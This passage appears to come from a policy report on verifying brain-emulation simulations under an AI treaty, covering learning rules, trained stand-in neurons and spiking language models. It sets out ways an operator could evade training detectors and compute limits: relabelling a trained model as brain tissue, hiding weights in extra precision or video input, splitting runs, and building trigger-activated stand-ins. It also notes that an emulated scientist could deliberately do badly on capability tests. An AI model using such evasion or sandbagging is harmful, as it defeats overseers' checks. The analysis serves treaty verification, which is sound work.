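This approximation saves a lot of memory. Computing the exact gradient as the simulation runs would require tracking how every neuron depends on every synapse, which takes 23 trillion numbers for the microcircuit. E-prop tracks only how each synapse affects the neuron it feeds, which takes 300 million numbers.

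One of Bellec and colleagues' tests copied an experiment on rodents. The network received cues on the left and right of a virtual track, then had to turn towards the side with more of them. Error signals arrived only in the last 150 milliseconds of a 2.25-second trial. The network learned the task with e-prop, though a little more slowly than with a backward pass. E-prop also performed nearly as well as that method at recognising speech sounds, in networks of 800 to 2,400 neurons.

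NEST, a standard brain simulator, already includes e-prop, which Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) added in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*. A verifier that approved recent versions of NEST without restrictions would therefore also approve e-prop.

They also changed when the program calculates synapse updates. Updating every eligibility trace at every one-millisecond step would move about 2,400 gigabytes per biological second in the microcircuit, compared with about 14 for delivering spikes through fixed synapses. Their version stores a short history for each neuron and waits for a spike before calculating a synapse's update. In one form, the updates cluster at the start of each batch of examples, and the program can use Adam, a standard AI optimizer that keeps two running averages per synapse. In another, every spike triggers a small update.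 Both forms learned to recognise handwritten digits equally well, so a network can learn the same task with or without a distinct update phase.

In speed tests, Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues ran e-prop on networks of up to 2 million neurons, with about 10,000 synapses per neuron. Simulations with STDP ran slower than those with fixed synapses, and simulations with e-prop ran slower still. But the neurons fired at a set rate regardless of their input, so the tests do not show that e-prop can train a network of that size.

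### Backpropagation through time

AI developers can also train a spiking network with a full backward pass. The obstacle is that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in voltage usually has no effect on its output, and the gradient is zero. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain the usual solution. The forward pass keeps the real spikes, but the backward pass replaces the spike's derivative with a smooth bump around the threshold, called a surrogate gradient:

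$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial U} \;\rightarrow\; \sigma'(U - \vartheta)$$

$S$ is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't, $U$ is its voltage and $\vartheta$ the threshold.

The program then treats each time step as one layer of a very deep network, a method called backpropagation through time (BPTT). It runs the simulation forward, saves every neuron's state, and works back from the last step to the first. Leaving out the leak in the voltage, the error assigned to neuron $i$ at step $n$ and the resulting change in the synapse from neuron $j$ are

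$$\delta_i[n] = \sigma'(U_i[n]-\vartheta)\Big(g_i[n] + \sum_k w_{ki}\,\delta_k[n+1]\Big), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\sum_n \delta_i[n]\,S_j[n-1]$$

where $g_i[n]$ is the neuron's direct effect on the error at that step.

If BPTT saves two 32-bit numbers per neuron at every 0.1-millisecond step, the microcircuit's saved states take up 6.2 gigabytes per simulated second, which would fill an H100's memory in about 13 simulated seconds. A simulation that only runs forward can discard each state after using it. Under BPTT, memory use should climb during the forward pass and fall during the backward pass, unless the program reserves the space in advance. Bellec and colleagues think the brain is very unlikely to learn this way, because it would have to store every intermediate state and then calculate backwards in time.

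### What detectors would notice

The classifiers and current probes in earlier sections learned to recognise AI training that has a backward pass and an optimizer update. Only the last rule in the table always has both.

| Rule | Signal beyond the two neurons' activity | Extra storage | Backward pass | Optimizer update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDP | none | one or two numbers per neuron | no | no |
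| Three-factor rule | a reward signal | one number per synapse | no | no, but perhaps a pass through all synapses after a reward |
| E-prop | an error signal for each neuron | one number per synapse or a history per neuron, plus two per synapse with Adam | no | optional |
| Surrogate gradients with BPTT | the error, traced back through every step | every neuron's state at every step | yes | yes |

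A simulation with spike-timing-dependent plasticity should look much like one with fixed synapses, only slower and with more memory traffic, so plasticity alone probably wouldn't cause a training detector to flag an honest neuroscientist's work. But the detector might also miss a network that was learning something else by a similar rule. A signature check could miss it too if its reference recordings include plasticity, because changing the data a network learns from doesn't necessarily change the chip's signals much.

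The missing test described earlier should therefore include simulations that learn. *NeuroTrain* (2026), an open framework for benchmarking local learning rules in spiking networks, could supply some of the programs.

The hardware limits what an operator could gain from this blind spot. At 39 bytes per synaptic event, an H100's memory can supply data for at most 86 billion events a second with STDP. In ordinary training at 40% of peak speed, the same chip uses and adjusts 66 trillion weights a second, counting each weight once per token. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but they differ by a factor of about 770, so even a rough comparison shows a large gap. An operator could close much of that gap by running a local rule as dense matrix multiplication, but this would keep the tensor cores busy, and a secure meter would record the arithmetic even without a backward pass.

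### How well the rules train useful models

The size of the risk also depends on what a network can learn with these rules. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) compare the best published results. They call a rule strictly local if it sends no error signal back through the network in any form. STDP meets that definition, but e-prop does not because it broadcasts errors from the outputs.

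The survey found no strictly local rule that had matched backpropagation on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 categories, or on a GPT-type language model. The table gives some of the results collected in the survey.

| Method | How errors reach the weights | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDP, 6,400 excitatory neurons | no error signal | 95% on handwritten digits | no ImageNet result |
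| Forward-Forward | each layer has its own score | 26% on ImageNet | 76% with backpropagation |
| Weight Mirror | back through the layers, by separate learned connections | 76.6% on ImageNet | 77.1% with backpropagation |
| QKFormer, a spiking network | backpropagation with surrogate gradients | 85.7% on ImageNet | similar to modest non-spiking models |

Spiking networks can therefore do well on a demanding test, but the best one used the method that detectors are most likely to recognise. Weight Mirror almost matches backpropagation without copying the forward weights, but it still sends errors back through the layers, and a verifier might be able to detect that computation.

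Research on the more local rules mostly involves small problems. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) notes that researchers seldom test layered networks with Hebbian learning, the family that includes STDP, on anything as hard as CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. Researchers have made progress on narrower tasks. In *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026), the best rules stored about three times as many patterns as the plain Hebbian rule.

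These results could soon be out of date. *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a multi-layer spiking network that learns from broadcast feedback and a three-factor rule. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes a computer search for new rules, based on the hypothesis that short formulas using only information at the synapse can also solve harder problems. Al Mubasher and Awad say their conclusion would change if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on ImageNet or a GPT-type language model with similar training compute. A treaty body could treat that result as a reason to tighten its rules on plasticity.

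The human brain is also evidence that a rule without BPTT can support very capable learning. Nobody knows the full rule, but a faithful emulation of a person would have to include something that worked equally well. If such an emulation succeeded, the current weakness of local rules would no longer provide much reassurance.

### Four definitions of training

A permit for simulation needs to define which kinds of learning count as training. Three cases show how the possible definitions differ: an emulated mouse remembers where it found food, a spiking network learns from rewards to balance a pole, and a large spiking network learns to predict text.

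| Definition of training | Mouse's memory | Pole balancing | Text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a listed algorithm | no | no | depends on the algorithm |
| Leaves a lasting change in the weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Fits the model to an outside objective or data | no, unless an experimenter set the task | yes | yes |
| Produces a dangerous capability | no | no | depends on the result |

A list of algorithms is the easiest test to apply, because inspectors can check the code for a backward pass. A list of gradient methods would cover nearly all of today's large AI models, but an operator could avoid it by switching to an unlisted algorithm. It is also not always clear which algorithms count as "gradient-based". With the right feedback weights, e-prop computes the exact gradient in a network without loops, but only an approximation in a network with them. An operator could also avoid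 sensors that look for a backward pass by switching algorithms, because these sensors respond to the method of calculation.

A definition based on lasting weight change is much harder to evade, because the verifier can compare the synapses before and after a run without understanding the rule that changed them. But the definition would count every emulation that forms memories as a training run. It would also miss some learning, since a network can hold information outside its synapses. In the cue-counting task, Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues attribute the network's memory of the cues to slow changes in the neurons' firing thresholds. The treaty would also have to specify how long a change must last to count.

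The objective and the data come closest to the ordinary meaning of training. Somebody chose to make a network predict text, whereas nobody chose what the mouse should remember. Experiments on learning are harder to classify. If a neuroscientist repeated the cue-counting task with an emulated mouse and rewarded correct turns, the experiment would have an outside objective, yet a permit should allow exactly this kind of research. An emulated person who read a library would also be learning from text. And a network can learn without a stated objective, as the STDP network in the table of results did when it learned to tell digits apart without labels.

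The drafters ultimately care about capability. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by what a system could do, and their draft lets the treaty's technical body pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities. A capability test would not flag the mouse or the pole balancer, whatever learning rules they used. However, it can identify a dangerous model only after some training has happened. It would also be awkward to apply to emulated people. An emulated scientist might have advanced abilities before learning anything new, and could refuse the test or deliberately do badly.

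The draft's definition includes reinforcement learning, so it clearly covers the pole balancer if that network counts as an AI. The size limits make this harmless, because 1,000 attempts would take something like $10^{14}$ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the amount that requires inspection. It is less clear whether the definition covers STDP, which is a learning method but doesn't explicitly optimise anything.

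A workable permit could require the operator to declare simulations whose weights change, and use the objective and data to determine which of those count as training. Capability tests would make most sense for the largest simulations, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What a verifier would have to rule out

Permitting plasticity is dangerous if an operator can then train a large network on outside data and use it as an AI model. To rule that out, the verifier would need to know what the network learned from and what happened to its synapses afterwards.

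The input log described in the section on proofs would help with the first question. E-prop needs target outputs or rewards, which the program has to receive or generate, so they should appear in the log or the code. STDP has no targets, but the log would still show whether the program received the sights and smells of a virtual maze or a large collection of text. For the second question, the verifier could require the operator to keep the final synapses in the monitored facility and declare any later use of them.

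Plasticity makes the log harder to check. Each checkpoint of the microcircuit would need 1.2 gigabytes of synapse strengths, so saving ten per biological second would produce 12 gigabytes. Saving less often would give a re-run more time to diverge from the original, even if the operator was honest. When Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues compared two versions of e-prop on the same task, rounding differences altered the weights slightly, which made some neurons fire in one run and not the other. The network still learned the task, but a verifier comparing individual spikes might have concluded that the operator had cheated. Arithmetic that gives identical results on every run would therefore matter more for a simulation that learns than for one with fixed synapses.

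The treaty would also have to specify which operations count towards its limits. In the microcircuit, STDP adds about 4 billion operations per biological second to the 10 billion that the rest of the simulation uses. If the ratio were the same in a human emulation, and only the operations that change synapses counted, the emulation would reach the $10^{24}$-FLOP limit in about three days instead of 28 hours.

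The draft's limits could work for a mouse emulation even if every operation counted toward them. By the higher of the survey team's two estimates, a mouse emulation running in real time would need inspectors after 12 to 23 days and reach the ban after three to six years, longer than most mice live. A human emulation that could form memories would need an exemption before it started.

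## Simulations built from trained parts

A brain simulation whose synapses never change can still depend on AI training. Modellers increasingly use gradient descent to set a simulation's parameters before it starts, and some replace parts of the simulated brain with trained neural networks. A verifier therefore has to distinguish a fitted model of brain tissue from an AI model labelled as a brain simulation.

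### What a brain scan leaves out

An electron microscope can show which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it reveals very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Modellers can estimate some of these properties from recordings of a living brain by adjusting a simulation's parameters until its neurons behave like the recorded ones. But no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The survey team expects wiring diagrams of larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in those brains remain limited. Emulations of larger animals will therefore probably rely more on estimated parameters.

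### A fly's visual system, fitted to film clips

The best-known example is a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits, which Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

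$N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$, counted from microscope images. The sign $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 if those synapses excite and −1 if they inhibit, and comes mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses. The function $f$ leaves positive voltages unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and $e_i$ is the light signal that reaches the fly's photoreceptors.

That leaves the time constants $\tau$, the resting voltages $V^{\text{rest}}$ and the strengths $\alpha$. Neurons of the same type share these values, so there are 734 unknowns: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths. The team calculates that without the wiring data, a model that shared parameters between cells in a similar way would have about 3 million unknowns.

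Lappalainen and colleagues found the 734 values by training the model to estimate how each part of a scene was moving in 23 sequences from an animated film. The training used no recordings of neural activity. A small separate network, the decoder, converted the model's voltages into motion estimates, and backpropagation through time adjusted both over about 250,000 updates. The team fitted 50 models this way and compared them with 26 earlier studies of real flies.

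Taken together, the 50 models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds to brightening or to darkening. They also predicted that cell types T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion, as they do in real flies. Models with the same wiring but random parameters predicted the brightness responses well and direction detection poorly, so training recovered something about the fly that the wiring alone did not supply.

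Fitting the models did not produce a unique answer. One kind of T4 cell prefers upward motion in real flies, but it preferred downward motion in some of the fitted models and had no preference in others.

Fitting one model took very roughly $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, judging from the sizes of the network and decoder. Fitting all 50 would have taken about $10^{17}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the amount at which the draft treaty requires inspectors.

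### Detailed neurons and gradient descent

The fly model treats each neuron as a single point. Models that include branches and ion channels have many more unknown parameters, and until recently modellers mostly searched for good values by trial and error. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that calculates gradients through such models.

One test simulated 2,000 branched neurons with a million synapses. Simulating a fifth of a second of activity took 21 seconds on one A100. Computing the gradient, which measures how the result depends on each of 3.2 million parameters, took another 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing the parameters one at a time would have taken more than two years. Across the tests, computing the gradient took 3 to 20 times as long as running the simulation.

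Researchers have used Jaxley to fit models of single neurons to laboratory recordings, and a model of a mouse retinal cell to 15,000 pairs of images and calcium readings. They also used it to train a network of 64 branched neurons to recognise handwritten digits. That network had about 106,000 trained parameters and was right 94.2% of the time. An approved-code list that included Jaxley would therefore allow both brain modelling and ordinary machine learning, since the main difference is in the data and the measure of error.

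### Networks that stand in for neurons

A modeller can also train a deep network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, then run the network instead. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that one such network, by Beniaguev and colleagues, has 9.2 million trainable parameters. The paper's own version uses finer time steps and has 31 million.

If the smaller network runs once per simulated millisecond, it performs about 18 billion FLOP per biological second, roughly twice Cremonesi and Schürmann's count for a fully branched neuron. It can still run faster, because most of its work is dense multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently.

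Newer stand-ins cover many neurons at once. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron (*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, November 2026). For the most heavily sampled type, the training data came from 810 detailed models of 16 cells. Given an injected current and a few measured properties of the cell, the network predicts the voltage at the cell body. Its voltage errors were 1.7 to 2.7%, and it ran up to 3,640 times faster on a graphics card than the detailed models did on an ordinary processor. Its spike counts were off by 12 to 19%. The detailed models differed from real recordings by more than that, so the stand-in was usually not the main source of error.

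Other modellers replace only the part of a neuron that they don't understand. Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, put a small neural network inside the membrane equation, where it supplies an unknown current:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I_{\text{known}} + I_{\text{learned}}$$

In one test, researchers removed the potassium channel from a simulated neuron and trained a neural network in its place, using a single voltage recording. The network recovered the channel's opening and closing behavior in 85% of attempts with clean data and 40% with the noisiest data. The researchers also replaced a neuron's branches with a learned current, which cut the computation needed to simulate the neuron by up to a factor of ten. In both cases, the trained network runs at every step of the simulation.

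Another group of models predicts recorded activity without representing the mechanism. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Researchers can adapt it to a new mouse with little extra data, and it predicts responses to kinds of images absent from its training set. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the network is a simulation, not an emulation, because it matches the outputs by other means. Neuroscientists already use such models in place of experiments. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using a model to screen more than a million images per neuron, and warns that its conclusions depend heavily on the model.

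Replacing neuron models with trained networks removes much of the physical difference that a verifier could use to tell brain simulation from AI. If thousands of simulated neurons share one trained network, the chip can read the network's weights once and apply them to every neuron. The tensor cores would be busy and the memory reads regular, as they are when a language model processes a prompt.

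### Language models with spikes

AI developers have also used spikes in language models. In *SpikingBrain* (2025), Pan, Feng and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, into two models whose units communicate in spikes. They copied over the existing weights, changed how the model relates words to one another, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. On a GPU, each unit outputs a whole number of spikes in a single step, and the chip then multiplies matrices as for any other language model. The team dropped the voltage leak because it made training harder and less stable.

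By the $6PD$ formula, converting the 7-billion-parameter version took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, below the draft treaty's inspection threshold. For its successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started from a 4-billion-parameter model and used fewer than 7,000 A100-hours, including a version that handles images. That is under $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The language version kept more than 95% of the original model's performance on general tests. An operator could therefore turn an ordinary language model into a spiking one without permission.

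Developers can also train spiking language models from scratch. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, September 2026) reports one with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper's models came close to ordinary ones at language understanding but were clearly worse at predicting text.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, measured how that disadvantage changes with scale. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and surrogate gradients, and trained matching models without spikes for comparison. Spiking added 0.34 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) to the prediction error at $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP but only 0.23 at $10^{19}$. A larger model, with 2.44 billion parameters and $10^{20}$ FLOP of training, came within 0.03 nats of the error they had predicted for it. If the gap kept shrinking at the same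 rate, it would disappear at about $10^{22}$ FLOP, but they say nobody has tested this.

Some designs also avoid the matrix multiplication that a verifier might look for. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) replaces it with sparse additions. *BiSpikCLM* (2026), which is trained to copy a larger "teacher" model, avoids it too.

The word "spiking" in a declaration is therefore almost useless as evidence. The fly model reproduces a real brain circuit but has no spikes, because many neurons in the fly's early visual system don't produce them.

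| Model | Signals between units | Source of the wiring | Parameters trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | spikes | random, matched to measured averages | none |
| Fly visual system | continuous voltages | brain scans | 734, plus the decoder |
| Jaxley digit network | spikes | invented, with some neuron shapes from real cells | about 106,000 |
| SpikingBrain-7B | spike counts | a language model | about 7 billion |

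### An emulation without a scan

*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a proposal on an online forum, is the extreme case of using trained parts. Its author proposes growing a simulated brain from the beginning of its development instead of scanning a real one, but calls the idea very speculative and claims no expertise.

Under the proposal, researchers would first simulate the chemistry of proteins, adjust the simulation until it fitted laboratory data, and train a model to imitate it with less computation. They would then use the protein models to simulate the structures inside a cell, train models of those structures, and continue up to whole cells and then a developing nervous system. The author argues that an emulated person has to be able to learn anyway, which means simulating how neurons grow and form connections in adulthood. Simulating development from the start might then be only a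 little harder. Each stage could also need relatively little data, because millions of identical proteins or cells share the same parameters.

The work would begin with roundworms, partly to avoid creating simulated people who suffer. The author expects the work to take longer than building superintelligence, so it would need a long pause in AI development. One commenter objected that a general pause would also stop progress on the AI protein models that the proposal depends on. The author replied that the pause should cover only general-purpose models above some level of ability. The same commenter doubted that the simulated people would be safe, since they could copy and modify themselves and might come to value life differently. In response, the author would forbid self-modification at first, then let one closely watched volunteer try small changes.

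This would be the hardest kind of emulation to verify. Nearly every component would be a trained network, and there would be no scan of an individual brain to compare it with.

### Whether partial emulations help AI developers

Some people who fear advanced AI oppose emulation research for a related reason. They accept that a complete human emulation could be valuable, but point out that researchers would have to get many parts of the brain working first, and AI developers could take any part that made their own systems more capable. If the project stalled halfway, which these critics think likely, the world would get more capable AI without the emulation. They think trained parts make this worse. Training a component that works is easier than training one that works the way a human brain does, so each gap filled by machine learning could make the result more capable but less human.

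One reply is that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. The critics agree, but say that brain emulation is not yet advanced enough to offer much. Another reply is that researchers could map the brain's wiring without working out its learning rules. That would give AI developers less to use, but the emulation could not form new memories and would soon stop behaving like the person being emulated. Secrecy might also work in theory, but many people would have to keep the whole project secret for many years.

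Developers are already trying to reuse brain wiring. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) builds a general image-recognition system around the fly's visual wiring and tests it on tasks from handwritten digits to ImageNet and medical images.

The best available comparison suggests that the wiring gives no advantage on the fly model's own task. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) trained ordinary image networks to estimate motion in the same film. Ten of the fly models reduced the error by about 6% on average, compared with predicting no motion. Ordinary networks reduced it by 9% with the same number of parameters as the fly models, and by 15% with about a million. Most of the test clips were probably in the fly models' training data, which should have lowered their error. Dhawan cautions that the two kinds of network differ in much more than wiring.

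The SpikingBrain teams also found that realistic neurons hindered large-scale training. So for now, the evidence that emulation work speeds up AI is weak. It would be much stronger if someone worked out how the brain learns so much from so little data, which a working emulation that could learn might reveal.

### How an operator could misuse trained parts

If a permit allows fitting, an operator could train a language model and claim that the cluster was adjusting synapse strengths to match recordings. Legitimate fitting can also use a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, so detecting these steps would not distinguish the two.

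The operator could also train a model elsewhere, perhaps illegally, and run it on the simulation cluster disguised as a piece of brain tissue. The size of the trained parts would not necessarily look suspicious. A mouse emulation with 1,000 cell types and a 9.2-million-parameter stand-in for each would contain 9.2 billion trained parameters, more than SpikingBrain-7B has.

### Checking where the parameters came from

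The laboratory that scans a brain could send the verifier a hash of its data before anyone builds a model. The verifier could later check that the wiring in the simulation came from that scan.

Even an honest operator's model is rarely an exact copy of its scan. Lappalainen and colleagues combined two partial reconstructions, with 1,801 neurons in total, and repeated the pattern across the eye. For a few cell types, they had to guess whether the synapses excite or inhibit. The verifier would therefore need both the scan and the program that turned it into the model. The operator would also have to keep good records from the start. Dhawan found that the files released with the fly models no longer show which clips were used for training and which for testing.

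A resemblance to anatomy is weaker evidence than a link to the original data. In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, researchers trained a network to predict neural activity, and the positions it learned from that activity lined up with the recorded layout of the cells.

The verifier could also count how many parameters the operator measured and how many it fitted. The fly model has 2,959 measured values (604 signs and 2,355 synapse counts) and 734 fitted ones, a ratio of about four to one. Including the decoder's 7,427 fitted parameters changes the ratio to nearly one to three, so the rules would have to specify whether to include decoders.

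The number of fitted parameters is more informative than the ratio. 734 32-bit values take up about 3 kilobytes, far too little to hold a useful language model. But if only a thousandth of a human emulation's 1 to 3 million gigabytes were fitted parameters, that fraction could hold 500 billion to 1.5 trillion 16-bit weights, as many as a very large language model has. The limit on fitted parameters should therefore be a fixed number for each cell type, and the operator should have to justify exceeding it. The verifier should also require the operator to store measured values no more precisely than the scan supports, because extra digits could hold hidden weights.

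### Licensing the fitting phase

A cleaner arrangement would separate fitting from simulation. The operator would fit the model under a training licence with its own compute limit, then send the verifier a hash of the finished parameters. The simulation cluster would be allowed to load only those parameters. Because fitting is training, the operator could keep a training transcript and the verifier could re-run parts of it.

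The limit would have to be far below the treaty's general threshold, since converting a language model to spikes takes less than $10^{22}$ FLOP. A limit of $10^{19}$ FLOP per component would be thousands of times what one fly model needed. It would stop a conversion like SpikingBrain2.0, whose 14 billion tokens of continued training took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP by the $6PD$ formula. Someone could still train a small language model under this limit, and the verifier would have to add up the compute allowed across licences to check that the operator was not splitting one large run into many small ones.

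Fitting a whole mammal's brain at once would take much more computation. The fly model's training covered about 792,000 seconds of simulated activity (250,000 updates, each with four clips of 0.79 seconds). Suppose a mouse emulation needed the same amount, and that computing the gradient took 3 to 20 times as much computation as the simulation, as it does in Jaxley. The higher of the survey team's two estimates for a mouse is 5 to 10 quadrillion FLOP/s. The fit would then take between $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP (using the low ends of both ranges) and $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (using the high ends), enough to require inspectors. With the team's lower estimate, the fit would stay below the threshold for inspectors. A human brain would take 24 to 160 times the amount that the draft treaty bans outright.

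Nobody knows how much activity a mammal's brain would need, so these figures show only the rough scale of the problem. They still suggest that emulating a human brain under such a treaty would require either fitting one cell type at a time, as Ghafourpour and colleagues did, or a special exemption.

### Testing behaviour

A verifier could feed test currents to a supposed simulated neuron and compare its response with recordings from real neurons. Genuine simulations would often fail a strict test. The responses of Deistler and colleagues' retinal cell model had an average correlation of only 0.25 with those of the real cell. An earlier version of Ghafourpour and colleagues' stand-in produced too few spikes near the firing threshold, according to *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026).

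Testing the whole model also has the opposite problem, because a network with no biology may pass. Flies can perceive a pattern as moving backwards if it switches between light and dark as it moves. Dhawan found the same illusion in many of the fly models at some speeds, but also in the ordinary image networks. Flies also turn when they see certain motionless patterns of light and shade, but none of the 50 fly models reproduced this for both versions of the pattern.

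Tests inside the model are more demanding. The verifier could switch off a cell type and check whether the expected ability disappears. When Dhawan silenced the output of the T4 and T5 cells, motion detection largely failed in 40 of the 50 models. A language model relabelled as a visual system would have no cells that behave this way, unless the operator had built them in. But the test would have cast doubt on the other ten fly models, which are all genuine.

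A determined operator could also build a stand-in that behaves like a neuron until it receives a coded input, and then works as an AI model. Response tests would probably never find that input. The verifier could instead require the smallest network that reproduces the neuron well enough, which would leave less capacity for anything else.

### Limiting the input

Training a language model takes a huge amount of text, so a verifier might limit how fast data can enter the simulation. A natural limit for a human emulation is the rate at which human senses deliver data. A common estimate, extrapolated from guinea pigs, is that one human retina sends about 10 million bits a second.

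If each of DeepSeek-V3's roughly 15 trillion training tokens takes 16 bits, enough for a vocabulary of 65,536, the data would arrive in

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 16\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 2.4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about nine months. Smaller jobs would need much less time.

| Training data | Tokens | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Full training of a large model | 15 trillion | 278 days |
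| SpikingBrain conversion | 150 billion | 2.8 days |
| SpikingBrain2.0 conversion, language part | 14 billion | 6.2 hours |
| Saunders and colleagues' largest model | 7.1 billion | 3.2 hours |

Nine months is already short for a treaty that might last decades, and an operator could shorten that time. Saunders and colleagues' largest model predicts text well enough to compress it to about 4 bits per token, which would cut nine months to about ten weeks but require extra computation. If the cluster ran 300 copies of the emulation and each had its own allowance, the full 15 trillion tokens could arrive within a day.

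The operator might also load the text before the simulation began. The text would take up 30,000 gigabytes, only 1 to 3% of the size of a human emulation. And in reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training data, so it needs little outside input.

The limit would be more useful if it applied to the whole cluster and to each second of simulated time. A human emulation running 65 times slower than real time would then take nearly 50 years to receive the 15 trillion tokens. The limit should also match the sensory input of the animal being simulated. The fly model receives 721 brightness values 50 times a second, or about 290,000 bits a second at 8 bits per value. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens would take 26 years to arrive, but the data for the SpikingBrain2.0 conversion would still take only nine days.

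The verifier therefore has to check the content of the data as well as the amount. If a virtual world supplies the input, the operator can commit to the world's program in advance, and the verifier can rerun it to see whether it produces the same images. Recorded video is harder to check, because small changes in brightness could carry hidden text. The verifier could add random noise to the video to disrupt the text. The fly models should tolerate some noise, since Lappalainen and colleagues added it to the clips during training. An operator could still get text through by repeating it, but more slowly.
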